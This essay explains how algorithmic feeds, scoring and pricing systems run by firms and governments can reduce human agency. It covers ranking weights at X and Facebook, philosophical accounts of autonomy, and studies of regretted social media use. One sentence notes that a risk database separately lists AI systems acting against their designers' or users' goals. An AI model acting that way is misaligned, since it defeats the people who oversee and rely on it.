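# How algorithmic systems run by firms and governments can reduce human agency

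## What the systems optimise and who sets the goal

Firms and public bodies leave more and more routine decisions about people to software. It picks the posts a person sees, helps a lender approve or refuse a loan, and sets the price of a taxi ride and the driver's share. The *operator* is the firm or public body that runs a system and sets its goal. An *affected person* is anyone whose options, information, pay or entitlements the system changes, whether or not they chose to use it. Affected people usually do not choose the system's goal. *Agency* is the capacity to form intentions and act on them effectively. Algorithmic systems may reduce it when they move people towards ends that those people would not choose on reflection.

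Somebody has to express a goal as a number before software can optimise for it. The *objective* is the quantity that the operator builds the system to maximise or minimise. Engineers cannot measure satisfaction or trustworthiness directly, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable substitute such as clicks for satisfaction or past repayments for trustworthiness. The usual proxy in online services is *engagement*, which means measured use of the service, such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent.

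For *The Future of Human Agency*, published in February 2023, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technologists, executives, researchers and activists whether, by 2035, designers would build AI systems so that people could easily control most of the tech-aided decisions in their lives. Of these, 56% said no and 44% said yes. Pew calls the canvass nonscientific, and the sample was not random, so the split is weak evidence of what experts in general think. The written answers are more useful. Christopher Savage, a lawyer, expected most such systems to come from organisations with "an interest in steering people's decisions in particular ways". Robert Atkinson, who runs a technology policy institute, argued in effect that the market prevents this, because companies cannot sell systems that people don't use, and people won't use systems that don't improve their lives. His argument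 is decent for products that the affected person chooses but poor for credit scores, where the customer is the lender.

*What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's database of more than 1,700 risks drawn from 74 earlier frameworks, also has a category for "Loss of human agency and autonomy". The category covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems, and AI systems making decisions that diminish human control. The definition does not mention operators, although an operator has usually decided that the system should make those decisions.

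A feed or a credit score can reduce a person's agency while doing exactly what its operator wants. Making the system more accurate would serve the operator better but would not necessarily help anyone else. An AI that escapes its operator's control is a different problem, which the MIT database lists separately, under systems that act against the goals of their designers or users.

### Four kinds of system

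| Kind of system | Operator | Affected people | Typical objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds that rank content | Social media, video, music and news services | Viewers, and everyone who posts or publishes there | Engagement, or how many users keep coming back |
| Scores that decide on benefits, credit or jobs | Welfare agencies, lenders, employers | Claimants, borrowers, applicants | Fewer wrong payments, defaults or bad hires |
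| Software that sets prices and pay | Retailers, landlords, ride-hailing and delivery firms | Buyers, tenants, drivers, couriers | Revenue, profit margin, or orders filled at low cost |
| Conversational assistants | AI companies, and firms that build assistants into their own products | Users, and third parties whom the advice concerns | Answers that people rate highly, and continued use |

Most of these objectives look harmless. James Morris, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, wrote in Pew Research Center's *Expert essays on human agency and digital life (continued)* that Netflix wants to suggest films its customers should like, and Amazon wants its customers to find things they will buy and like. But he worried because these firms use large files on each person to work out which stimuli produce the response they want.

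Some of these systems are easier to avoid than others. Anyone can delete a social media app, but Half Hour's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), a blogger's own answer to the Pew question, cites the decision to let someone buy a large item on credit as a clear example of one that person doesn't control. Most people who use assistants do so voluntarily, but the assistants' objectives still matter because so many people use them. PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates* put the monthly users of Meta's assistant alone at more than a billion in 2025.

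Algorithmic systems can also affect people who don't use them. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) uses navigation apps such as Waze as its teaching case. The app finds each driver the fastest route, and its objective, minutes saved per trip, doesn't account for the people who live along that route. When enough drivers follow it, heavy traffic runs through the streets of residents who never installed the app, and the local authority loses some of its ability to coordinate who drives where.

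### How a feed chooses

Feeds are the best documented of these systems. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) drew on company blogs, engineers' papers and leaked documents, and found much the same sequence of four stages across the large platforms.

1. *Moderation.* Automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules, or flag them for a lower rank later.
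2. *Candidate selection.* A cheap, rough method cuts what may be millions of remaining items to about 500 that might plausibly interest this user.
3. *Ranking.* A more expensive model gives each candidate a score for this user at this moment, and the system sorts the candidates by score.
4. *Re-ranking.* The system adjusts the order so that the list works as a whole, for example by pushing down a fifth post from the same author.

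Platforms vary the sequence. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X (formerly Twitter) published in August 2026, describes a system that gathers a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. X keeps the extra 15 because it runs visibility checks after ranking and expects them to remove some posts. When re-ranking, X also lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author. The second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep progressively less, down to a floor of 25%.

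The ranking stage is where the objective enters. Machine-learning models first predict how likely this user is to like the post, comment on it, share it and so on, having learned from records of what users did before. A formula then combines the predictions into one number. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical study of how feeds bear on authenticity, quotes a simplified version from Thorburn and colleagues:

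Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P(like) is the predicted probability that the user will like the post if it appears, and the other probabilities are defined in the same way. The last three terms are penalties, which is why Thorburn and colleagues say that no real platform optimises for engagement alone.

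Suppose two posts have equal expected viewing times and equal penalties, so only the first three terms affect which ranks higher. One is useful, such as a clear explanation of a tax form, with probabilities of 0.10 for a like, 0.01 for a comment and 0.005 for a share. It scores 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.18. The other is infuriating, with probabilities of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.02 respectively, and scores 0.04 + 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.42. The infuriating post ranks higher, although a user is two and a half times as likely to like the useful one.

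The platform can change which post ranks first without any change in the users or the predictions about them. If it raises only the weight on a like, the two posts tie at 0.58 when the weight reaches 5, and the useful post wins above that. A clickbait penalty could have the same effect. At the original weights, the infuriating post would lose its lead if the platform's classifier rated it 2.4 percentage points more likely to be clickbait than the useful one.

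### Why the weights are a decision about values

Better data would improve the predictions, but platforms would still have to decide how many likes a comment is worth. Thorburn and colleagues describe several ways in which platforms set such weights. Staff may favour one type of engagement, as YouTube does with watch time, or tailor the weights to each user. Some platforms have an algorithm search for the weights that maximise a single overriding measure, such as how many users return. Whoever picks that measure is still making a value judgement, even though this method looks more objective. Any of these methods may produce a feed that serves users well, to the extent that the operator has decided it should.

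In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block a state law on addictive feeds for minors and called personalised feeds a "mirror" of users' own interests, according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026). This description seems to leave out the operator. It fits the predictions, which come from what users have done, but not the weights, which the operator sets.

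X's code shows the weights used in a real system in unusual detail. The Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) dates their publication to 13 August. The model makes about sixty predictions for each post. At release, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report to the moderators −234. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take that action, and that the formula never counts what other people have already done. Many readers were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are also very rare, so their weight has to be large for the prediction to affect the score. Some of the difference between two weights therefore reflects how often the actions occur, so the weights are not a direct measure of what X cares about.

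Some choices are harder to explain by arithmetic. When Twitter released an earlier version of its code, the Knight First Amendment Institute noted with approval that the formula appeared to ignore whether a user would pause over a post, since people slow down for trashy content that they would never share. The 2026 formula counts viewing time, with a weight of 0.004 per predicted second. The weights also keep changing. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, tracked the weight for tapping "not interested", which went in four steps from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December.

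### How operators test a change

Operators mostly decide on such adjustments by *A/B testing*. Engineers randomly split users into two groups, give one the changed version and the other the old one, then compare the groups on measures chosen beforehand. Because the split is random, a difference too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the change. If the chosen measures improve, the operator releases the new version to everyone.

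The method can pick up very small effects when the groups are large, and these are valuable to a firm with billions of users. TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* reported in 2026 that, according to Meta, its largest update yet to how it ranks Reels, its short videos, raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%, a change no user would notice. A company that ships many such updates and keeps the ones that raise sessions ends up with a product shaped to increase sessions, even if nobody designed it that way.

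The test cannot show whether the measure was a good one. It is also bad at detecting changes in what people post. Publishers write for the whole audience at once, so if a new formula leads them to write angrier posts, users in both groups see them and the comparison shows no difference.

### Facebook's change of weights in 2018

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that start conversations, especially among friends and family. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, gave examples such as a friend seeking advice, and warned publishers that their reach might fall. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

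*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) later described the change, drawing on internal documents. Facebook had built a measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point. A reaction emoji, or a reshare without text, earned five. A significant comment, message or reshare earned thirty, with multipliers for how close the two people were. Staff also discussed a motive that the company had said less about. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

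The change mostly worked by Facebook's own measures. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had said it would, which is evidence that platforms don't only maximise time. The decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook each day. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful. But in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse, and company researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking.

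That figure is one team's estimate about itself. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that the formula rewarded divisive content, but the company had lost traffic and so had an interest in complaining. A Facebook spokesman answered that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed, and he is probably right that a ranking change did not create them. The narrower claim that the points rewarded anger has better support, because Facebook's own data scientists reached that conclusion and political parties in several countries described the same incentive.

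Facebook came to prioritise protecting MSI, its proxy for meaningful interaction. Its data scientists proposed removing a boost for posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares. Early tests on civic and health content reduced the spread of false material, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely, but according to an employee's memo the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook partly reversed course in 2021, when it began expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. It also cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero, as *How Facebook Fills the Feed* records.

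The people who set these goals are far senior to the engineers who tune the weights. Exhibits in the 2026 trials over social media and young people include a 2016 email that gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. The Daily Journal reported on later internal "milestones" that projected daily use of Instagram rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg disputed the plaintiff's reading of them. He testified that he had stopped giving teams targets for time and wanted them to create value instead, on the assumption that "if something is valuable, people will do it more", according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. Meta (2025) still told investors that better recommendations had raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads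 in a single quarter. On Zuckerberg's assumption, these increases are evidence of extra value and so are consistent with his testimony, but people also spend time on things they wish they had left alone.

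## Agency and endorsement

People who spend an hour on Instagram and wish they hadn't have a complaint, even if nobody made them open it and the hour did them no harm. Besides agency, the complaint could be about three things. *Autonomy* is governing oneself by one's own desires and values. *Freedom of choice* is the range of options that nobody has closed off. *Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for them.

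Any one of the four can fail even when the other three do not. For example, a woman who has decided, after some thought, not to invest in arms manufacturers might use an app to choose among twelve pension funds.

- She loses some freedom of choice if the provider drops a fund that she would never have picked. Nothing else changes for her.
- She loses agency if the app describes the funds so badly that she picks one full of arms shares. All twelve funds were open to her, her aim was her own, and the fund pays as well as the right one would have, but she failed to do what she meant to do.
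- She loses autonomy if the app's charts and badges leave her with an urge to trade every day. She trades skilfully, makes money and has every option she had before, but she wishes she didn't have the urge.
- She loses welfare if she picks exactly the fund she wanted, for reasons she still stands by, and its value falls by a third.

People can also lack autonomy in just one part of their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of addicted smokers, who may govern themselves well in general but have no control over their smoking. A feed is more likely to weaken someone's autonomy in one area than across their whole life.

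Some writers use "autonomy" to mean a right as well as a psychological condition. *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, a survey of the philosophical debate, takes this distinction from the philosopher Thomas Hill. The right protects people against attempts to undermine their self-government, so even a failed attempt can violate it. If a manipulative advert changes nobody's mind, the advertiser may still have wronged the people who saw it.

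### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (reprinted in Watson 1982, *Free Will*) gives the best-known account of what makes a desire one's own. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something or not to do it. A person's *will* is the first-order desire that moves them to act. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have a certain desire.

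Frankfurt also distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting that desire to move one to act. His example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug, so as to understand his patients, but has no wish to take it. A *second-order volition* is the stronger attitude of wanting a particular desire to be one's will. A person has one if, for example, they want their desire to concentrate on work to win out over their desire to check their phone.

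Frankfurt then compared two addicts who both always give in. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he takes the drug, he can truthfully say that his craving moved him against his will. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, may feel the same conflict and may plan cleverly how to get the drug, but he never considers which desire he wants to act on. Frankfurt allowed that adults can be more or less wanton. Most people are probably wanton to some degree about habits as small as scrolling.

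He also described a willing addict, who is delighted with his condition. According to course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt concluded that this addict takes the drug of his own free will but that his will is not free, because he would have craved the drug whatever he thought of the craving. Frankfurt's distinction is between freedom of action, which is doing what one wants, and freedom of the will, which is having the will one wants to have.

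Gerald Dworkin's account adds a condition on how the approval came about. In his earlier formula, people are autonomous if they identify with their desires and values after critical reflection, and if nothing has influenced that identification in a way that makes it alien to them. He called this second condition *procedural independence*. Dworkin later put more weight on the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. He used the example of Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast to sail safely past the Sirens. Odysseus gives up freedom of choice but keeps his autonomy, because the ropes serve a goal he set himself.

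### Volitional alignment

Brown applies Frankfurt's idea to feeds under the name *volitional alignment*. People have it to the extent that they act on desires they reflectively endorse. Volitional alignment and self-understanding are the two halves of Brown's account of authenticity. Brown's example of someone who lacks volitional alignment is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to practise law enough to do it every day, but she does not endorse that desire and wishes she were a painter.

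According to Brown, feeds work against volitional alignment by design, because they learn from behaviour that carries little information about second-order desires. Suppose a user skips one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. The platform records the same twelve seconds whatever her reason for stopping. She may have enjoyed the video and want more like it, or it may have caught her eye though she has no preference between the two. She may think it a waste of time and prefer videos like the one she skipped, or think both a waste and want something else. She may have watched it out of hatred, or not watched it at all because her husband was talking to her.

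"By design" is a little strong, because the platform formulas in the previous section also count reports and taps on "not interested", which are closer to considered judgements. But Brown is right about viewing time. When a feed that relies on it shows people what they would want to want, the match is, in Frankfurt's phrase, "only a happy chance".

### A working test

Frankfurt and Dworkin wrote about people and their desires, but their work suggests a test for judging the influence of software. Under this test, an influence reduces a person's agency to the extent that the person would reject it, or the goal it serves, if they understood and reflected on it.

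The word "would" is necessary because most people have never thought about how their feed ranks posts, so they have neither approved nor rejected it. It also makes the test easy to abuse, because operators can claim that users would approve, and critics that they would not, without asking any users. The best evidence is what people decide once they have the relevant information and an easy way to refuse.

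The test is narrower than the definition of agency because it picks out only the reductions that a person has reason to object to. A patient who agrees to a general anaesthetic, for example, loses all capacity to act for an hour but has no reason to object.

Addiction is a poor guide to how well such a test works, although philosophers rely on it heavily. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog points out that observers already think heroin is bad. They will therefore deny that the craving belongs to the addict's true self, whatever the addict thinks of it. Cases about which people have weaker moral views are more useful.

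Suppose that ten years of satellite navigation have left a driver unable to read a map. As long as the device works, she is better at getting where she wants to go than before. Most commuters would probably accept that trade if someone explained it to them, and for them the device does not reduce agency by this test. A mountain rescue volunteer might well refuse it, which seems right because the skill matters more to the volunteer's plans. A commuter who accepts the loss of skill could still reject the goal of the routing, for instance if the app sent her past shops that had paid for the traffic.

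A user who asks an exercise app to nag her at six in the morning is binding herself in advance, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. She may hate the nagging at six and still endorse it. The app's operator also wants her subscription, but that alone is no more reason to reject the app than it would be to reject a gym. She would have a reason if the operator's goal conflicted with hers. If the operator had learned that users who break a streak tend to cancel, and so kept nagging her while she was injured, she would presumably reject both the nagging and its purpose.

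### The feed that its user enjoys and regrets

Brown cites experimental evidence on users who enjoy a feed and later regret it, from a 2022 paper by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song. They let participants set limits on their phones' screen time that were hard to override. Although they weren't paid to do so, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. These people evidently wanted to use their phones less than they did. But they kept most of their screen time, so the result supports the view that they objected to how much they used their phones, not to using them at all.

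One can reasonably ask why the regret should outrank the enjoyment. Watson (1975) pressed this objection against Frankfurt in *Free Agency*. He argued that second-order volitions are just desires, so bringing them into a conflict only adds more competing desires. A person might not care which second-order desire wins, and third-order desires would have the same problem. Frankfurt answered that a decisive commitment ends the series of higher-order desires, which Watson called arbitrary.

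*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) separates structural attempts to repair the theory from procedural ones. Structural replies, such as Frankfurt's, depend on how a person's desires fit together. Procedural replies, such as Dworkin's, depend on how the person came to endorse those desires. In later articles Frankfurt relied on wholehearted identification with some desires over others. T. M. Scanlon reread twenty-five years of those articles and saw a shift from asking which desires a person owns to describing an ideal of psychic health. That may be a good ideal, but it doesn't explain why a divided person's regret should count for more than their enjoyment.

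Watson's own solution is more useful here. He distinguished wanting from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet while seeing no value in doing so. People's values are the principles and ends that they would set out "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as those of a good and defensible life. People use these values and their factual beliefs to judge what to do, all things considered. They act unfreely when something else moves them to act against such a judgement. Because these judgements are mostly about what to do and not about one's own desires, Watson doesn't need a hierarchy of higher-order desires.

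Regret about a feed therefore deserves weight when it expresses a judgement of this kind, and some regret doesn't. Watson noted that upbringing can leave people feeling guilty about things they see nothing wrong with. A viewer whose parents thought watching television was idle may feel bad about an evening on the feed that she judges well spent, and in that case the feed passes the test. Watson also observed that a desire can colour a person's judgement while it lasts, so what users say about a feed halfway through a session is weaker evidence than what they say the next morning.

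A platform might reply that the taste for gossip was the viewer's own all along. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) gives this reply some support by arguing that an alcoholic's desire to drink may be a central part of who she is, even if she sincerely wants it not to move her. This is a good objection to Frankfurt's claim that the unwilling addict is moved by a force other than his own, but it is a weaker defence of the platform. A barman who keeps refilling the alcoholic's glass appeals to a desire that is her own, but she would still reject what he is doing.

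### Approval that the influence produced

Cool reflection helps less when an influence is the only reason people approve of it. In his 1982 introduction, Watson asked about the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from infancy to like their lives. They might well have the will they want to have. Watson conceded that this problem affects his own theory as much as Frankfurt's.

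Dworkin's procedural independence is meant to exclude such cases, but it is hard to say what makes an approval not a person's own. Everyone's values depend on influences they didn't choose. A woman who loves opera because a friend dragged her to it for a year now approves of the friend's persistence, but only because it changed her taste. Brown describes a BBC journalist, Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting series and playlists with lesbian and bisexual themes. She treated the suggestions as a reason to ask questions about herself, which she answered on her own.

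So an approval cannot be dismissed just because it depends on the influence. A better test is to tell people how their approval came about, give them time away from the influence, and see whether they still approve. The opera lover would still approve of her love of opera. Huxley's citizens may be unable to consider any other way of living, in which case the test is inconclusive even if they still approve. Anyone who wants to condemn their society then needs other grounds, such as what the conditioning did to the citizens' ability to judge.

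Approval may also not exist until somebody asks about it. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences at the moment someone elicits them. In one experiment, people chose the bet that was more likely to pay out but then put a higher price on the bet with the bigger prize, so their preference depended on the form of the question. If Slovic is right, the test cannot work by uncovering a "true" want that already existed.

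Brown accepts that people construct desires, but replies that they need self-knowledge to do it well. The lawyer may have formed her wish to paint only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself in law. Whether painting would suit her still depends on facts about her, such as which surroundings and challenges she likes. The test therefore requires an answer that stays much the same however the question is worded, but it doesn't require a prior want. If users approve of a feed under one wording and reject it under another, neither the operator nor its critics can claim the users' endorsement.

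People also adapt their wants to poor options. Jon Elster named his 1983 book on the subject, *Sour Grapes*, after the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A courier who has only worked for apps that assign every job may say he prefers not having to choose. If he came to like this because nothing else was available, he will approve of a system he would have rejected if he had had better options.

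Elster distinguished this unnoticed adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want what one can get. The Stoics recommended such training as a way to preserve autonomy, an idea that *Constructing the Inner Citadel* also discusses, and someone who undertakes it knowingly has not obviously lost anything. To judge the courier's case, one would need to know whether he would keep his preference if other work were open to him, which often can't be tested. But because adaptation mostly pushes people towards approving of what they have, a rejection from someone with few options is stronger evidence than an approval.

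### Endorsement by a person and by a public

A driver is furious when a speed camera fines her. She also voted for the camera in a local referendum, and when she calms down she still wants everyone on that road, including herself, to drive slowly. The camera therefore passes the test for her. Her case fits Rousseau's idea of moral freedom, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* quotes as "obedience to the law one has prescribed to oneself".

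Her neighbour voted against the camera, has read the accident reports, and still thinks it is pointless. By the test, the camera slightly reduces his agency, but the council hasn't necessarily wronged him. A public can endorse a rule through a vote or another shared procedure even if some of its members reject it on reflection, and there could be no traffic law if every driver had a veto.

The driver herself may later reject the rule she helped to authorise. She might stop believing that cameras prevent accidents, and then the vote would still stand but she would no longer endorse the rule. Or the council might start placing cameras where they bring in the most fines. Because she voted for safety, she could reject this new goal without having changed her mind.

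With commercial feeds, the gap is usually reversed. Many users may endorse what a feed does for them, although no public has ever approved its objective. Users can approve of a feed and still be subject to domination, meaning power over their choices that they do not control. Their approval also covers only their own feeds, not what the same ranking does to everyone else. A user who was happy with Facebook in 2018 could still have objected, as a voter, to a formula that rewarded political parties for outrage.

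## What people do and what they say they want

Operators rarely ask users whether they approve of a feed, and mostly infer what users want from their behavior. Economists call a preference inferred from behavior a *revealed preference*, and one that people report when asked a *stated preference*. The formulas that rank posts by predicted likes, comments and viewing time depend mostly on revealed preferences.

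The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 so that economists could study demand without measuring satisfaction. A shopper who takes pears when she could have had apples has revealed a preference for pears. The theory requires only that her choices be consistent, so she shouldn't take apples on another day when pears are also available.

There is a good case for trusting behaviour over surveys, because people have to give something up when they act on a preference. Someone who watches YouTube for an hour loses the chance to spend that hour on anything else. Telling a researcher that he would like more documentaries requires no such sacrifice, and he may only want to sound like someone who watches them. Users can also delete an app in seconds, so if they open it every day for years, they presumably get something from it. The IEA's *Amartya Sen as paternalist*, an essay from a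 British free-market think tank, defends the traditional liberal view that choices are a reasonable guide to what people value, and warns that doubting them can lead to paternalism.

Amartya Sen, the economist whom the essay criticises, had argued in *Rational Fools* (1977) that the inference "presumes both too little and too much", an objection he first made in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). It presumes too little because choices are not the only evidence of what people want, and too much because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare may be only one. A man who watches every video his sister sends him may be doing it for her sake.

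Sen also thought the theory was close to circular. If economists define a person's utility as whatever their consistent choices maximise, then an altruist and an egoist both maximise their own utility. In a passage in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he asked whether one ordering of preferences could describe a person's interests, their welfare, their idea of what should be done and what they actually do. He wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

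Choices can be sensible even when the theory counts them as inconsistent. In *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, Osmani retells Sen's example of a guest who leaves the last apple on the table so as not to look greedy, but would take one if there were several. The theory counts this as inconsistent because the guest chooses nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over nothing in the other. His choice depends on what else is on offer. On a feed, the operator decides what is on offer, so a commuter who watches a clip of a street fight has shown only that he preferred it to whatever he expected to come next.

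Sen's argument shows that people's choices can differ from what they want, but not how often this happens. A grocer who restocks whatever sells will usually be right about what customers want. To criticise feeds in particular, one has to explain when choices are a poor guide to what people want.

### Potato chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives such an account, starting with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping he will move it somewhere else. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right.

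Their model divides a user's decisions between an impulsive part, which they call system 1, and a reflective part, system 2. They treat the reflective part's preferences as the user's real ones. The user works through a stream of items, such as videos, and four quantities determine how the session goes:

- *v* is the average value of an item to her while she is still interested.
- *W* is what the time spent on one item would be worth to her elsewhere.
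- *q* is the probability, after each item, that her reflective interest continues.
- *p* is the probability, after each item, that impulse carries her on to the next one before she considers leaving.

While her interest lasts, she gains v − W from each item. The number of items in this part of the session is on average 1 + q + q² + …, which equals 1/(1 − q). Once her interest ends, further items are worth nothing to her and each one costs her W. She would now like to stop, but impulse may keep her watching for another p + p² + … items, which equals p/(1 − p). Adding the two parts together gives:

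Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The user also knows roughly what a visit is worth to her, so she doesn't open the app if the expected utility is negative. Suppose that v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and the operator can change only p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness".

| p | Expected items per session | Expected utility |
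|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | 0, because she quits | 0 |

Suppose an operator cares only about users' welfare but can observe only session length. He tests a change that raises p from 0 to 0.5, finds that sessions are 10% longer, and releases it to everyone. Users are now 10% worse off. If the change had instead raised q from 0.9 to 10/11, with p still at 0, the test result would have been the same, with sessions growing from 10 items to 11, but utility would have risen to 11. If the operator keeps making the content more moreish, sessions double in length while the value of a visit falls to zero, and then his most engaged users suddenly delete the app.

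A profit motive would probably make this problem worse, but in the model it occurs even without one. A browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed for the user's benefit would make the same mistake if it had the same data.

Moreish content isn't always bad for people in this model. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish. If v is 2 + 0.4p in the example above, utility rises at first and peaks at 11 when p is 0.5. As p increases further, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls, reaching zero when sessions are nearly 24 items long. If p is always 0, longer sessions do mean happier users, which is the assumption behind the revealed-preference argument.

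In the model, the freedom to leave protects a user only from doing worse than she would without the app, provided she judges correctly what her visits are worth. An operator can still reduce what she gains from 10 to just above 0. Measuring how many users come back would do little to reveal this loss, because a user returns just as reliably for a visit worth 1 as for a visit worth 10.

### What Twitter users thought of their own feeds

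*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared a real feed with what its users said they wanted. Earlier studies had found that angry posts attract more engagement, but this could mean that people choose to follow angry accounts. To separate the algorithm's effect from that choice, Milli and colleagues needed to know what each person would have seen without the algorithm.

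In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then read all of these tweets in random order and judged what emotions the author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side.

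The results are in standard deviations (SD), which measure the typical spread of answers about the chronological tweets. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small difference and 0.5 SD a medium one. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 SD. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. The algorithm left people slightly happier but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms keep the versions of their algorithms that bring users back.

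Participants nevertheless rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 SD. This gives the operator some support, since people did not, on the whole, reject what the algorithm picked for them. But the difference is tiny, and Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed than with the chronological one. For political tweets, participants rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 SD lower. So the gap between what people did and what they said they wanted was mostly about politics, and an operator who looked only at engagement would have missed it.

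The audit covered a single moment for each participant, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. It may also understate the algorithm's influence. People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so the algorithm has partly shaped the chronological feed too.

### Paying to use less

Defenders of revealed preference can dismiss survey ratings as mere talk more easily than they can dismiss people who give up money or access to use an app less. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that in the screen-time experiment where most participants set binding limits on their own phones, they were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limit tool for another three weeks. That choice conflicts with the same people's scrolling, so an economist who wants to go by behaviour alone must decide which behaviour reflects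 what people want.

Allcott and colleagues define addiction by two measurable features. One is habit formation, in which using something now makes people use it more later. The other is a self-control problem, in which people plan to cut down and then don't. The limits tested self-control. To test for habit formation, the researchers paid another randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

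Habit alone isn't a sign that anything is wrong, since people also form habits they like. But habit makes a self-control problem worse, because each hour of unwanted use leads to more use later. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that participants would have used social media 48 minutes (31%) less per day if they had no self-control problems.

Participants varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Their wishes also varied, so a general claim about what users want from their phones will be wrong about many of them. In the survey before the experiment, about 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

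People can overuse social media and still benefit from it on balance. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year in total. They cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Using less made people only modestly better off. The payments raised an overall measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and the effect of the limits was too small to distinguish from chance.

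The researchers ran the experiment in 2020, before short videos took over many feeds, and recruited volunteers through Facebook adverts. When they reweighted the sample to match American adults, the estimated effect of self-control problems grew. *Digital Addiction* (2021), their original paper, also presents evidence that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. This bears on the argument that users can leave, because people who underestimate how long they will stay may keep opening an app that isn't worth it to them.

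### Apps that people use and wish away

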